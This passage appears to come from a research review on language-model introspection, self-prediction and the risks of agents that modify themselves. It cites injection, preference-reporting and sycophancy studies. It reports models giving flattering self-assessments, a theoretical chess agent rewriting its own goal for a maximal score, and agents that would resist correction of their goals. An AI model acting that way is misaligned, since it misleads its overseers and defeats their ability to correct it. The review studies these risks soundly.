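If behaviour alone can't settle what a detection consists of, examining the mechanism behind it may help. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this mechanism in Gemma-3-27B. They found that features late in the network, which they call gates, push the answer towards "no" by default. Earlier features respond to many kinds of disturbance and, when active, suppress the gates, so the model stops saying no. Naming the concept depends largely on other, later parts of the network. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's separation of noticing from naming, but the evidence comes from examining the model's components rather than its wrong guesses.

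Macar and colleagues also tested the suspicion that injections merely push a model towards "yes". If a single internal direction controlled that answer, a push the opposite way should make the model say no. They took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. In 23% of the pairs, both directions triggered a detection. A single yes-direction can't explain these cases, although they found that a single direction does account for a good part of why some concepts are easier to detect than others.

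The circuit seems to appear when a model is trained to prefer the better of two answers. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma claimed an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. The developers of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, publish a copy of it from each stage of training. It still made many false claims after the stage in which it learned to imitate good answers, but almost none after the next stage, which was the preference training. Even then, it claimed an injection only about 10 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't, and it rarely named the concept.

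Zou and colleagues studied the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between places in the text. They marked ten words in a text and injected a vector at one of them or at none. They used no judge and scored only the model's first choice among ten labels and "none". Three smaller open models found the right word 44% to 66% of the time, where chance is 10%. These rates probably overstate the models' general ability, because the researchers had kept the 300 concepts that the models located best. Two of the models correctly answered "none" in nearly 90% of the trials without an injection, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 63%.

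Small groups of attention heads in the middle layers affected whether a model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it named. Zou and colleagues copied the middle-layer heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model usually named the position from the later heads' run. When they reset the middle-layer heads to their undisturbed state, the model tended to answer "none" even though the later heads still carried the location, so a model can carry the correct location without reporting it.

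Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show how large the gap can be between the information in a model's activations and what the model can report. They disturbed one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the location from the model's activations at the point where it would answer. After the model had processed 8.4 billion tokens (pieces of text) of its initial training, the probe was right 98% of the time and the model 11%, which is chance. By the end of that training, the model was right 90% of the time. The probe scored 37% on an untrained network with random weights, compared with 11% when they scrambled the probe's training labels.

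This makes success at locating an injection less impressive. The disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to read, and a model can learn to use that trace without being able to inspect anything else about itself. The disturbances were also four times the size of a typical activation. When Rubin and colleagues applied them a few layers later, the fully trained model's score fell to 38%. The model could locate them without assistant training, but this is consistent with the finding about OLMo's later stages, because choosing among nine sentences is a different task from saying whether anything happened.

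The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Lindsey's claim. In some models, planting an internal state changes what the model reports, and the effect is too specific to be a general bias towards answering yes. The evidence that models know *what* they are thinking is much weaker, and comes partly from Gemma-3-27B and a few Claude models. Nobody has shown that a model represents a disturbance as a state of its own. The earlier features that suppress the gates could be part of a mechanism not much more sophisticated than the crude activation alarm that Singh and colleagues imagined. Zou and colleagues think that detecting an internal change can still count as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. This disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Neither side has evidence that a model can find the cause of an ordinary mistake.

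### Reporting what a choice depended on

A planted "bread" vector serves no function in the model, whereas someone diagnosing a failure needs to know what a decision depended on. The strongest evidence that models can report this comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new preferences by fine-tuning them on the choices of 100 characters, then asked the models about those preferences. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character followed the weighted-sum rule that Morris and colleagues had fitted to people's choices, but with random weights from −100 to 100. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so his preferences could not be guessed from common sense.

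The training examples contained only choices, 50 for each character, and never the weights. After training, the researchers used 50 new choices per character to infer the weights the models were actually using. These followed the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute without letting it state a choice, so it couldn't work out the answer by looking back at its choices. They then trained the models further on correct reports for half the characters, tested them on the other half, and swapped the halves.

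| Reports compared with weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's reports, instilled weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled weights, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled weights, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the model already had, before that training | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights the model already had, after that training | 0.71 | 0.70 |

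A correlation of 0.5 means that the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means a little more than half. After training, the models came close to the roughly 0.80 that people reached for homes. The last two rows show that training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had instilled, a task the models hadn't practised. This evidence is weaker, because a model could choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean by common sense and use the same common sense to say what would matter to him.

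Plunkett and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it to say that Macbeth likes low ceilings. When asked, the model would then recall a stored fact, which need not be about itself, without examining how it decides. If the fact and the decision process are in different parts of the model, an edit can change the process and leave the fact unchanged, so the report can't be used to check the edit.

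Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested whether a model's choices and its reports about them sit in different places in the model. They repeated the training on open models of the Qwen3 family and saved copies along the way. After 1,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. If learning a choice automatically brought a matching description with it, the two figures should have improved together.

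Next they trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the same character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For every model, they estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, on a scale where 1 means they are proportional. Similarity averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

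This is decent evidence against a separately stored description, at least in these models. The results would also fit a shared store of preferences that the model uses both to choose and to report, but that would help self-change, because editing the store should change the report too. The evidence is about groups of models, and some accurate reporters had low scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may be correct confabulators, models whose reports are true but don't come from the process they describe. The evidence also comes only from simple preferences over five attributes, which few real failures resemble.

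The smaller models in the same experiment, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to choose well, but their reports ended up *negatively* correlated with their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why. An agent that used such a report to correct an excessive liking for large flats would tend to strengthen it instead, a worse result than it would get by guessing.

### Which states can reach a report

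A model can report some of its states but not others. According to Zou and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) have examined which internal representations a model can put into words at all. The injection and preference experiments suggest some of the conditions under which a model can report a state.

Whether a model can report a state appears to depend partly on where in the network that state arises. In the models that Atkinson and colleagues found to report accurately, choosing and reporting both relied most on the trained components in layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate models, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. Information that enters the computation at layer 49 is too late to affect a step at layer 38. They tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences when they trained all 40 of its layers.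 Its reports became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Whoever edits a model may therefore have some control over whether it can later describe the edit, by choosing which layers to change.

Some kinds of content also seem easier to report. Macar and colleagues found that injected concepts were easier to detect the further they lay along a direction from words like "confused" and "ambiguous" to words like "facts" and "knowledge", and that concepts further along it also tended to be easier for the model to put into words. This could make diagnosis harder, since a failure may come from a vague tendency with no ready name. The rough-size path in the addition example may be one such tendency. Schoolbooks describe carrying the one, but people rarely describe adding as closing in on a number near 92, so the model had little to learn such a description from. Nobody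 seems to have tested that explanation.

A model's middle layers can also favour reporting a state that its final answer denies. Lederman and Mahowald estimated the odds of "yes" over "no" at each layer in trials where the models denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, the odds were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but they fell again in the last layers. Training may be part of the cause. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, and this can also lead them to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 11% to 64%, and false claims rose from zero to 7%. A denial from such a model is therefore poor evidence that the state was absent.

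More direct training works better still. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector that the model adds to its activations on every input. On concepts not used in the training, the vector raised detection by 75 percentage points and correct naming by 55, with no increase in false claims. A model that can initially detect very little about its own states can evidently improve. But training rewards a correct answer however the model arrives at it. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which accurate reports about an internal signal relied on other signals that usually accompanied it. Such a report could fail after an edit that changed one signal and not the others, which is just when an agent would want to consult it. Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by including interventions on the signal in the training, so that the other signals no longer reliably indicated it.

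Rivera and Africa (2026) trained models to detect steering and, according to Zou and colleagues, found that models could detect it without resisting it. A model could correctly report that someone was pushing it towards an answer and still give that answer.

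## Whether language models can predict their own behaviour

An agent that knows why it failed still has to decide what to change. It needs to know how often it fails this way, because a rare failure may not be worth the side effects of a repair. It also needs to know how it would behave in other situations or after an edit. When tests are easy to run, it can learn both by running itself on a batch of examples. It needs to predict its behaviour when a situation is too rare, slow or dangerous to stage, and when it has to choose which of many possible edits to test.

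A language model can predict its own behaviour correctly without self-knowledge. A model that predicts it will apologise when a user complains will probably be right, but anyone who has used a chatbot could make the same prediction. An agent with only this general knowledge will miss whatever is unusual about itself, which may include the fault it is trying to repair.

### Predicting a single answer

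Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own replies. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's reply would be if it were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". They also asked whether the reply would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the option that made more money. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Before training, models were about as accurate as if they had always given the most common answer. After 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

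To test for privileged access, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first, using as many examples of the first model's behaviour as the first model was trained on. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, so a difference in ability can't explain both results.

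Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict a property of its own reply by self-simulation, in which it computes the reply internally and identifies the property without writing the reply down. An agent could do this without any beliefs about how it works. Self-simulation should get harder as replies get longer, and the trained models did struggle to predict properties of long outputs such as stories.

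*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the different objection that a model may predict itself better than a differently trained model can because it is more similar to itself, even if neither can introspect. You might likewise predict your twin's taste in films better than a stranger could, without access to her mind. The study asked models about grammar and compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to sentences, controlling for how similar the models were. As Lindsey summarises it, models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity would explain. He thinks models do model themselves better than they model others, because they share their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show awareness of their own processing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for privileged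 access as mixed.

An advantage that comes from similarity would still be useful to an agent, but it would shrink as an edit made the new version less like the one making the forecast.

### Predicting how often something happens

Repairing a fault such as giving in to pressure usually requires knowing how often the agent does it, not just what it will say next. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know this about themselves. They compared fifteen methods of prediction using nine evaluations and nine models, three of which they ran both with and without written reasoning.

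One evaluation measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model answered exam questions in many subjects, and after each correct answer a simulated user insisted that another option was right. For each subject, the researchers measured how often the model abandoned its correct answer, then asked it to predict that rate. They scored prediction methods by correlation, so a method did well if it predicted higher rates for the subjects where the model gave in more often. A method that predicted the same rate for every subject got zero.

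Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because each rate is measured from a limited number of samples and so is partly noise. Blandfort and Pawar estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation expected from a perfect predictor. They simulated measuring the same rates twice and took the square root of the correlation between the two sets. If the two sets correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, so a method that scores 0.4 reaches half the ceiling. They excluded cases where the two sets correlated at less than 0.5 and cases where a model never showed the behaviour.

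A low score also means little if there is nothing special about the model to know. If all models find law harder than geography, a model can predict its own results from general knowledge. To estimate how much of the behaviour was specific to each model, the researchers averaged the other models' measured rates and correlated the averages with the target model's rates. With $r_{\text{pool}}$ for that correlation and $c$ for the noise ceiling, the share specific to the model is

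$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for. If the other models' average correlates at 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, the other models account for 44% of the reliable variation, which leaves 56%. The estimate of this remainder was about 4% for accuracy on exam questions and about 97% for breaking company policy as an airline's customer-service agent. The estimate depends on which other models are in the pool, and it is an upper limit on what a model could know about itself, since a model might be unable to report some of its quirks.

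The table gives the average correlations with the target model's measured behaviour.

| What the models were shown | The model's answer about itself | The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general" | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When models had only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. Giving them the exact questions helped, but the typical score was still only 27% of the noise ceiling, and models did just as well when asked about AI agents in general. The 0.35 makes self-knowledge look worse than it is, because averaging many answers cancels out individual errors. In a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with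 the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

The most informative evaluation is probably one on discrimination, in which models made yes-or-no decisions about things like loans and parole. The researchers measured how much more often the models favoured applicants from one group than another. About 76% of the reliable variation was specific to each model, and the test questions contained everything the model would see when it made the decision. Yet answers about the model itself scored 0.26, the same as answers about AI agents in general. The airline evaluation is weaker evidence, because the models saw only the start of a long conversation and had to guess the rest.

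After the researchers controlled for the other models' behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with its own behaviour. This is weak evidence that models have some knowledge specific to themselves, though some of the correlation could come from general knowledge that the other models' behaviour did not reflect.

The frontier models in the study (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) described themselves no more accurately than the smaller ones, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

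### Giving the record to someone else

Blandfort and Pawar also showed models their own measured rates in some situations and asked them to predict the rest. The average correlation was 0.19. When they gave the same records to Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the tested models, its correlation was 0.28.

Claude Sonnet 4 might have been better at reading such records. To check, the researchers had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. The models scored 0.24 with their own records and 0.25 with the others', so they had no advantage in reading their own. An agent planning a change can therefore have another capable model read its log without losing accuracy.

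### The flattering bias

Models did consistently rate themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the general rate when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, they put their own rate higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less reliable than the comparisons they had planned in advance.

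Part of the reason may be that "would you?" sounds like a question about policy. A model that answers "I would not" may be stating a rule it has learned, which may not match what it does. In a separate test of wording, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the question was about the model itself, compared with 49% when it was about AI agents in general.

Explaining the behaviour more precisely could make a model's predictions about itself less accurate. In one evaluation, models could earn more points by choosing an answer they believed was wrong. Given only a general description, a Gemini model predicted that it would do this 75% of the time on average. When the researchers explained exactly what they were measuring, its prediction fell to zero. This is a problem for an agent trying to repair itself, because it would normally start from a clear description of the fault.

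Asking models about agents in general reduces the bias but doesn't reliably make their answers more accurate. In the same evaluation, across all the models, descriptions of their own behaviour understated the true rate by 2 points, while descriptions of agents in general overstated it by 31. Over all nine evaluations, the average error was about the same size for both questions.

### Would this change your answer?

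An agent choosing between edits to itself has to predict how its behaviour would differ under each. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, including whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. The researchers determined the correct answers by running the model on both prompts.

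Raw accuracy can be misleading, because a model whose answers change after only 5% of edits can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that uses only the overall rate at which the model's answers change. A result of zero means that the model predicts individual cases no better than this rule. Current models scored above zero on the whole, but were far from perfect. Some smaller models were better than several stronger ones at predicting whether an edit would change their answer.

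In one example, the researchers added a short misleading fact to a school maths problem. GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten, though both had predicted that their answer would stay the same. In another, they added an instruction to create variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_` in a simple program. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted that it still wouldn't write a loop, since the names didn't require one, but it wrote one in all five attempts, compared with two of five without the instruction.

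Both predictions describe a sensible response to the edit. The models seem to have worked out what the edit should do and assumed that they would behave that way. An agent that predicts the effects of its own edits like this will tend to miss side effects, such as the number-word rule making answers to questions about coloured objects worse.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in real conversations instead of planting it. An investigating model edited the prompt and measured which edits made the behaviour more or less common. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the inputs to `a` and `b` reduced this to 1 in 30, so the original names had evidently caused the error. The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit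 would change the behaviour substantially.

Training on these questions improved both models, even on kinds of conversation that had not appeared in training. The models were also given moral dilemmas in which the user had added an opinion, and asked whether removing the opinion would change their verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B never answered yes before training, and afterwards recognised only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

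Zeng and colleagues trained three smaller models by rewarding correct predictions. All three improved when trained on a mixture of question types. Training on a single type often helped with others, but unevenly. Training on long conversations with simulated users and tools improved two of the models on the original benchmark but made the third, Qwen3-8B, worse.

### Whether the improvement is introspection

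Neither team found consistent evidence that training had taught the models to use privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison from *Looking Inward* with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model on equal numbers of questions about itself and about the other. Each model then predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. On new investigations, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversation. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although models did have an advantage in predicting themselves in one pairing on one task.

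However, Karvonen and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2026) did find privileged access with the same two models, in a narrower test with hints planted in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model must first learn what another observer could learn before it can benefit from information only it has. With more varied questions, their own models may not have reached that stage.

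*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found an advantage in models' explanations of their own answers. A model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. This held in every family of models tested, including Gemma 3, whose models do not write out their reasoning before answering. But the other explanations all came from different families, so some of the advantage may be due to those models being less similar to the one being predicted.

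Even if some of this advantage is real, a capable outsider can often predict an agent's behaviour equally well, so the agent can check its own forecast against an independent one.

### Training changes what the model is predicting

Suppose a model answers yes to 80% of questions of a certain kind, and its developers train it to report "80%". The training changes the weights that also produce its answers, and it now answers yes only 60% of the time, so its report is out of date. The developers can measure the new rate and retrain the model, but that may change the rate again.

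Blandfort and Pawar describe this as a search for a fixed point. If $M_0$ is the original model and $G(M)$ is the result of training $M_0$ on a record of model $M$'s behaviour, the developers want a model for which

$$M = G(M)$$

In other words, training on the record of that model's behaviour produces a model that still behaves that way. They ran one round of this training on four models, measuring how much each tended to say yes whatever the question. All four became much better at predicting this tendency in themselves. The tendency moved by 0.05 on average in Gemma-4-31B and by 0.27 in Llama-3.3-70B. They conclude that the trained Llama partly describes how it behaved before training, though their figures don't fit this neatly, because its predictions correlated at 0.93 with its own tendency and only 0.74 with the training target.

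Training can also make a model look more self-aware by making it behave more like other models. On the discrimination evaluation, Gemma's description of itself improved by 0.41 after training. However, the other models' average behaviour also predicted Gemma's behaviour better, by 0.12, because Gemma now behaved more like them. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29. For Llama, the same subtraction reduces the gain from 0.22 to 0.09.

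These gains barely extended beyond the trained task. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama to predict single replies, as Binder and colleagues had done, its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its descriptions of its general behaviour and what it did rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that a model computes its next reply each time it answers, so training can connect that computation to a report. A rate across many situations may not be represented in any single computation, in which case training can only teach the model to memorise the rate. They haven't tested this explanation.

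Training a model to predict or explain its own behaviour can still work when that behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of a model they had trained to predict itself, and its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour without further training in prediction. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found something similar in models that were still learning to explain themselves. In a test on Qwen3-8B, the explanations matched the changed model better than the original when at least 70% of the training answers agreed with the model's current behaviour. At 60% or below, they matched neither version well. Zeng and colleagues studied much smaller changes and found no significant benefit from updating the training answers as the model changed.

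Karvonen and colleagues tried to keep the model's behaviour fixed while training it to predict that behaviour. They penalised changes in its responses to ordinary conversation, which kept its behaviour almost constant but did not improve its predictions. The method could suit developers who want a finished model to describe itself. An agent that is changing itself couldn't rely on it, because the edit is supposed to change its behaviour. The agent would have to measure its behaviour again after the edit and check whether its old predictions still held.

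## How an error about oneself turns into a bad change

People and language models are often wrong about themselves, but the harm depends on how damaging a wrong edit is and whether anything catches it. A small calculation, which uses made-up numbers and doesn't come from a published study, illustrates how these two factors combine.

### When a doubtful diagnosis is good enough

Suppose an agent's diagnosis is right with probability $p$. An edit based on a right diagnosis gains $G$, and an edit based on a wrong one loses $L$. On average, making the edit pays if $pG$ is greater than $(1-p)L$, which means

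$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If a bad edit does twice as much harm as a good edit does good ($G=1$, $L=2$), the agent should make an edit only when its diagnosis has more than a two-in-three chance of being right.

Now let the agent test each edit before adopting it. The test passes every good edit and rejects a bad one with probability $s$, so a bad edit does harm only when it slips through. The threshold becomes

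$$p > \frac{(1-s)L}{G+(1-s)L}$$

With $s=0.9$, the break-even threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/6, so an agent would still break even if five out of six of its diagnoses were wrong. Real tests also reject some good edits, but this matters less. Rejecting half of them would raise the threshold only to 2/7.

The test helps less when mistakes are very harmful. If a bad edit does 100 times as much harm as a good one does good, the test still leaves the threshold at 91%. Even a test that caught 99% of bad edits would only lower it to 50%.

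The calculation also assumes that the test is equally likely to catch every bad edit. This fails if the agent designs the test using the same self-model that produced the diagnosis, for instance by checking that it now writes numbers as words. Such a test can't catch an edit that is bad because the diagnosis was wrong, so $s$ is zero for that edit and the threshold returns to 2/3.

### Mistakes that repeat

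The probability $p$ is an average, and two agents with the same average can differ greatly in how many failures they eventually repair. Suppose each diagnoses half of its failures correctly on the first attempt. One guesses afresh every time, so after five attempts at the same failure it has a 97% chance of having been right at least once. The other is always right about the same half of its failures and always wrong about the rest, so it will never repair the rest, however often it tries.

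Persistence makes things worse for the agent with the blind spot. Suppose both agents keep proposing new edits until one passes the 90% test. The agent that guesses afresh ends up with a bad edit about 9% of the time. When a failure falls in the other agent's blind spot, all its proposals are bad and one in ten passes, so it eventually adopts a bad edit.

Many of the errors that psychologists and AI researchers have found seem systematic rather than random. The insomniac can blame stress after every bad night. Qwen3-4B repeatedly blamed itself for not following a rule that it had followed. A second opinion helps only if it doesn't share the same errors, and often it does. The observers in the job-applicant study held the same everyday theories as the participants, so they would have confirmed most of the participants' mistakes.

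An agent could get around a blind spot by occasionally trying edits that its self-model rules out. Suppose there are 20 possible causes, and the agent picks one at random in one attempt out of ten. It will then pick the true cause about once in 200 attempts. But a test that rejects 90% of bad edits would let through about 20 of them in that time, and the agent would find the right edit before adopting a bad one in only 5% of cases. To raise this above 80%, and so make up for the agent's lack of self-knowledge, the test would have to reject about 99.9% of bad edits.

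### The best of many attempts

An agent that tries many edits and picks the best-looking one can mistake luck for improvement, even when none of the edits does any harm. Suppose it tries ten worthless edits and measures the effect of each with random error, with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking edit will appear to gain about 1.54 on average. With 100 worthless edits, the apparent gain rises to about 2.5. If the agent measures the chosen edit again on fresh data, the gain will be zero on average.

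Searching can still be worthwhile. If the true effects of the edits vary as much as the measurement error does, the best-looking of ten will produce a real gain of about 1.1, but the agent will think it has gained 2.2. A good diagnosis reduces this overestimate by leaving fewer edits to try. The better-looking of two worthless edits appears to gain only 0.56.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study a more serious version, in which the agent can keep making itself more flexible. In one of their examples, a program sorts data into two classes using a curve, and it may add a term to the curve whenever that improves its score on the data it has. Each addition seems to be an improvement, but with no limit on the number of terms, the program will eventually be able to fit almost any data, including pure noise. Its score will then no longer show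 how well it will do on new cases.

An agent that can change itself provably keeps its general guarantee of being able to learn if and only if there is a limit on the flexibility of everything it could turn itself into. One proposed safeguard is to accept an edit only if it improves the score on separate data by a set margin and keeps the agent's flexibility below a cap that depends on the amount of data. The agent needs the cap because, as the number of candidates grows, the luckiest will eventually beat any fixed margin. The proof assumes that the data are independent examples from a source that never changes, which an agent at work in the world can rarely count on.

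### Changing the part that chooses

The edits described so far each helped or harmed the agent once. An edit can also change how the agent chooses later edits, so one mistake may lead to others. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when an ideal agent could safely change itself in this way. With every action in their model, the agent does something in the world and chooses the policy (the rule for picking actions) it will follow at the next step.

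They give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its goal of winning with a function that always returns the highest possible score. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the future:

- If it judges the future by the goals it will have *then*, it types the command, since every outcome will then count as perfect.
- If it judges the future by its present goals and foresees how the change would affect its play, it leaves its goal alone, because its later self would lose at chess.
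- If it uses its present goals but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it changes, then every self-change looks equally good to it. It might make a ruinous one by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the second kind of agent is safe in the sense that, if it starts out choosing perfectly, every version it turns itself into will also choose perfectly, as judged by the original goals. But those goals may be bad, in which case the agent will resist attempts to correct them. The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each change will do to it. This is the most important assumption for anyone whose self-model is unreliable, and Everitt and colleagues name it as the next one to relax.

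### Errors that grow and errors that don't

Real agents also choose imperfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but lets the agent make small errors. The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and it multiplies future utility by a discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, for each step of delay. The most it can expect from any point onwards is therefore $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if $\gamma=0.9$.

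Take an agent that sometimes chooses badly, but whose first choice, including the choice of its next policy, costs it at most $\varepsilon$ compared with the best one available. Tětek and colleagues show that by step $t$ its expected loss from then on can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

This happens because a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ is discounted to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when measured from the first step. A large loss can therefore stay within a small $\varepsilon$ if it comes late enough. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps and reaches its cap of 10 by step 67.

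Tětek and colleagues prove that this can happen, to within a factor of $\gamma$, by constructing an agent that does it. With these numbers, the agent acts perfectly for 66 steps, and at each step it switches to the next policy in a series. From step 67 on, the policies do the wrong thing forever. Judged from the start by the agent's own measure, the loss is less than 0.01.

An agent that chooses perfectly but has wrong beliefs about its environment fares differently. Suppose its probability for any event at the next step is off by at most $\varepsilon$. Its loss is then never more than

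$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With the same numbers, this bound is about 1.65 at both step 1 and step 1,000. The agent's ability to change itself does not increase it. The agent may be wrong about which policy is best, but it never adopts one that looks worse by its own beliefs, and each later version judges by the same beliefs. The 2 is there because the agent can both overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one.

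The two values of $\varepsilon$ measure different things, a loss of utility in one case and a probability in the other, so comparing them doesn't show that wrong beliefs are safer in general. The bound for wrong beliefs is higher over the first 49 steps, but only the other bound grows.

### Which kind of error is a false self-model?

Tětek and colleagues don't explain how an error about oneself leads to a bad change, because their agent is not part of its environment. It has beliefs only about what it will observe next, so it can't have false beliefs about its own workings. When it picks a new policy, it gets exactly that policy. Any explanation is therefore an inference from their results.

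A wrong belief about oneself is more like an error in choosing than a wrong belief about the environment, so the loss can grow instead of staying fixed. The proof that the loss stays fixed for wrong beliefs requires every later version to choose perfectly by those same beliefs, and an agent that is mistaken about what an edit will do can't guarantee this. It picks the successor it thinks would be best and gets a different one, which may choose badly by any standard. The third chess program is an extreme case. Even if it were right about everything in its environment and wrong only about how its changes affect its later choices, there would be no limit on how badly it might end up playing.

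Other false beliefs about oneself should do less damage. An agent that overestimates its skill at arithmetic and never improves it will keep making errors at about the same rate. The damage should grow only when a mistaken edit changes something the agent uses to choose later edits. Qwen3-4B was fairly safe in this respect because it could rewrite its instructions but not the weights that produced its diagnoses. An agent that fine-tunes itself is less safe, because training meant to remove one fault may also change how it diagnoses the next.

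Tětek and colleagues point out that an agent in their model wouldn't necessarily be protected by remembering that it makes mistakes, because its reasoning about its mistakes would be subject to the same errors. They leave open whether an agent that could reason more precisely about its own limits would be more reluctant to change itself.

These results describe the worst case, so they don't predict what a typical agent will do. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, nobody corrects it, and its errors may fall wherever they do most harm. For wrong beliefs, the last assumption doesn't matter very much. Tětek and colleagues describe an environment in which even randomly placed errors would cause a loss of about 0.11 with the numbers above, roughly a fifteenth of the bound. They have no such result for errors in choosing, and random mistakes seem unlikely to produce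 an agent that works perfectly for 66 steps and then fails forever.

Whether the late losses matter depends on why the agent discounts the future. If later utility is worth less, the agent's total loss is at most $\varepsilon$ and the late losses matter little. If its designers added discounting only to make the calculations manageable, they will care about step 67 as much as step 1. A patient agent also declines more slowly. With $\gamma=0.99$, the worst case takes 918 steps to reach its cap, although the cap is then 100.

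The model does not include testing each new version against the original goals, though such testing would prevent many of these declines. But a test of fewer than 67 steps would not catch the agent that Tětek and colleagues constructed, because the agent does nothing wrong before that point.

### Using a system's history when its workings are unclear

Someone who wants to take a drug to improve her memory can't calculate any of these bounds, and she may have almost no idea how her memory works. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a way to choose among such changes without that knowledge. They ask why people haven't already evolved that way if the change would be an improvement. Natural selection has acted on an enormous number of variations, so the absence of an apparently useful trait is some evidence that it has a hidden drawback.

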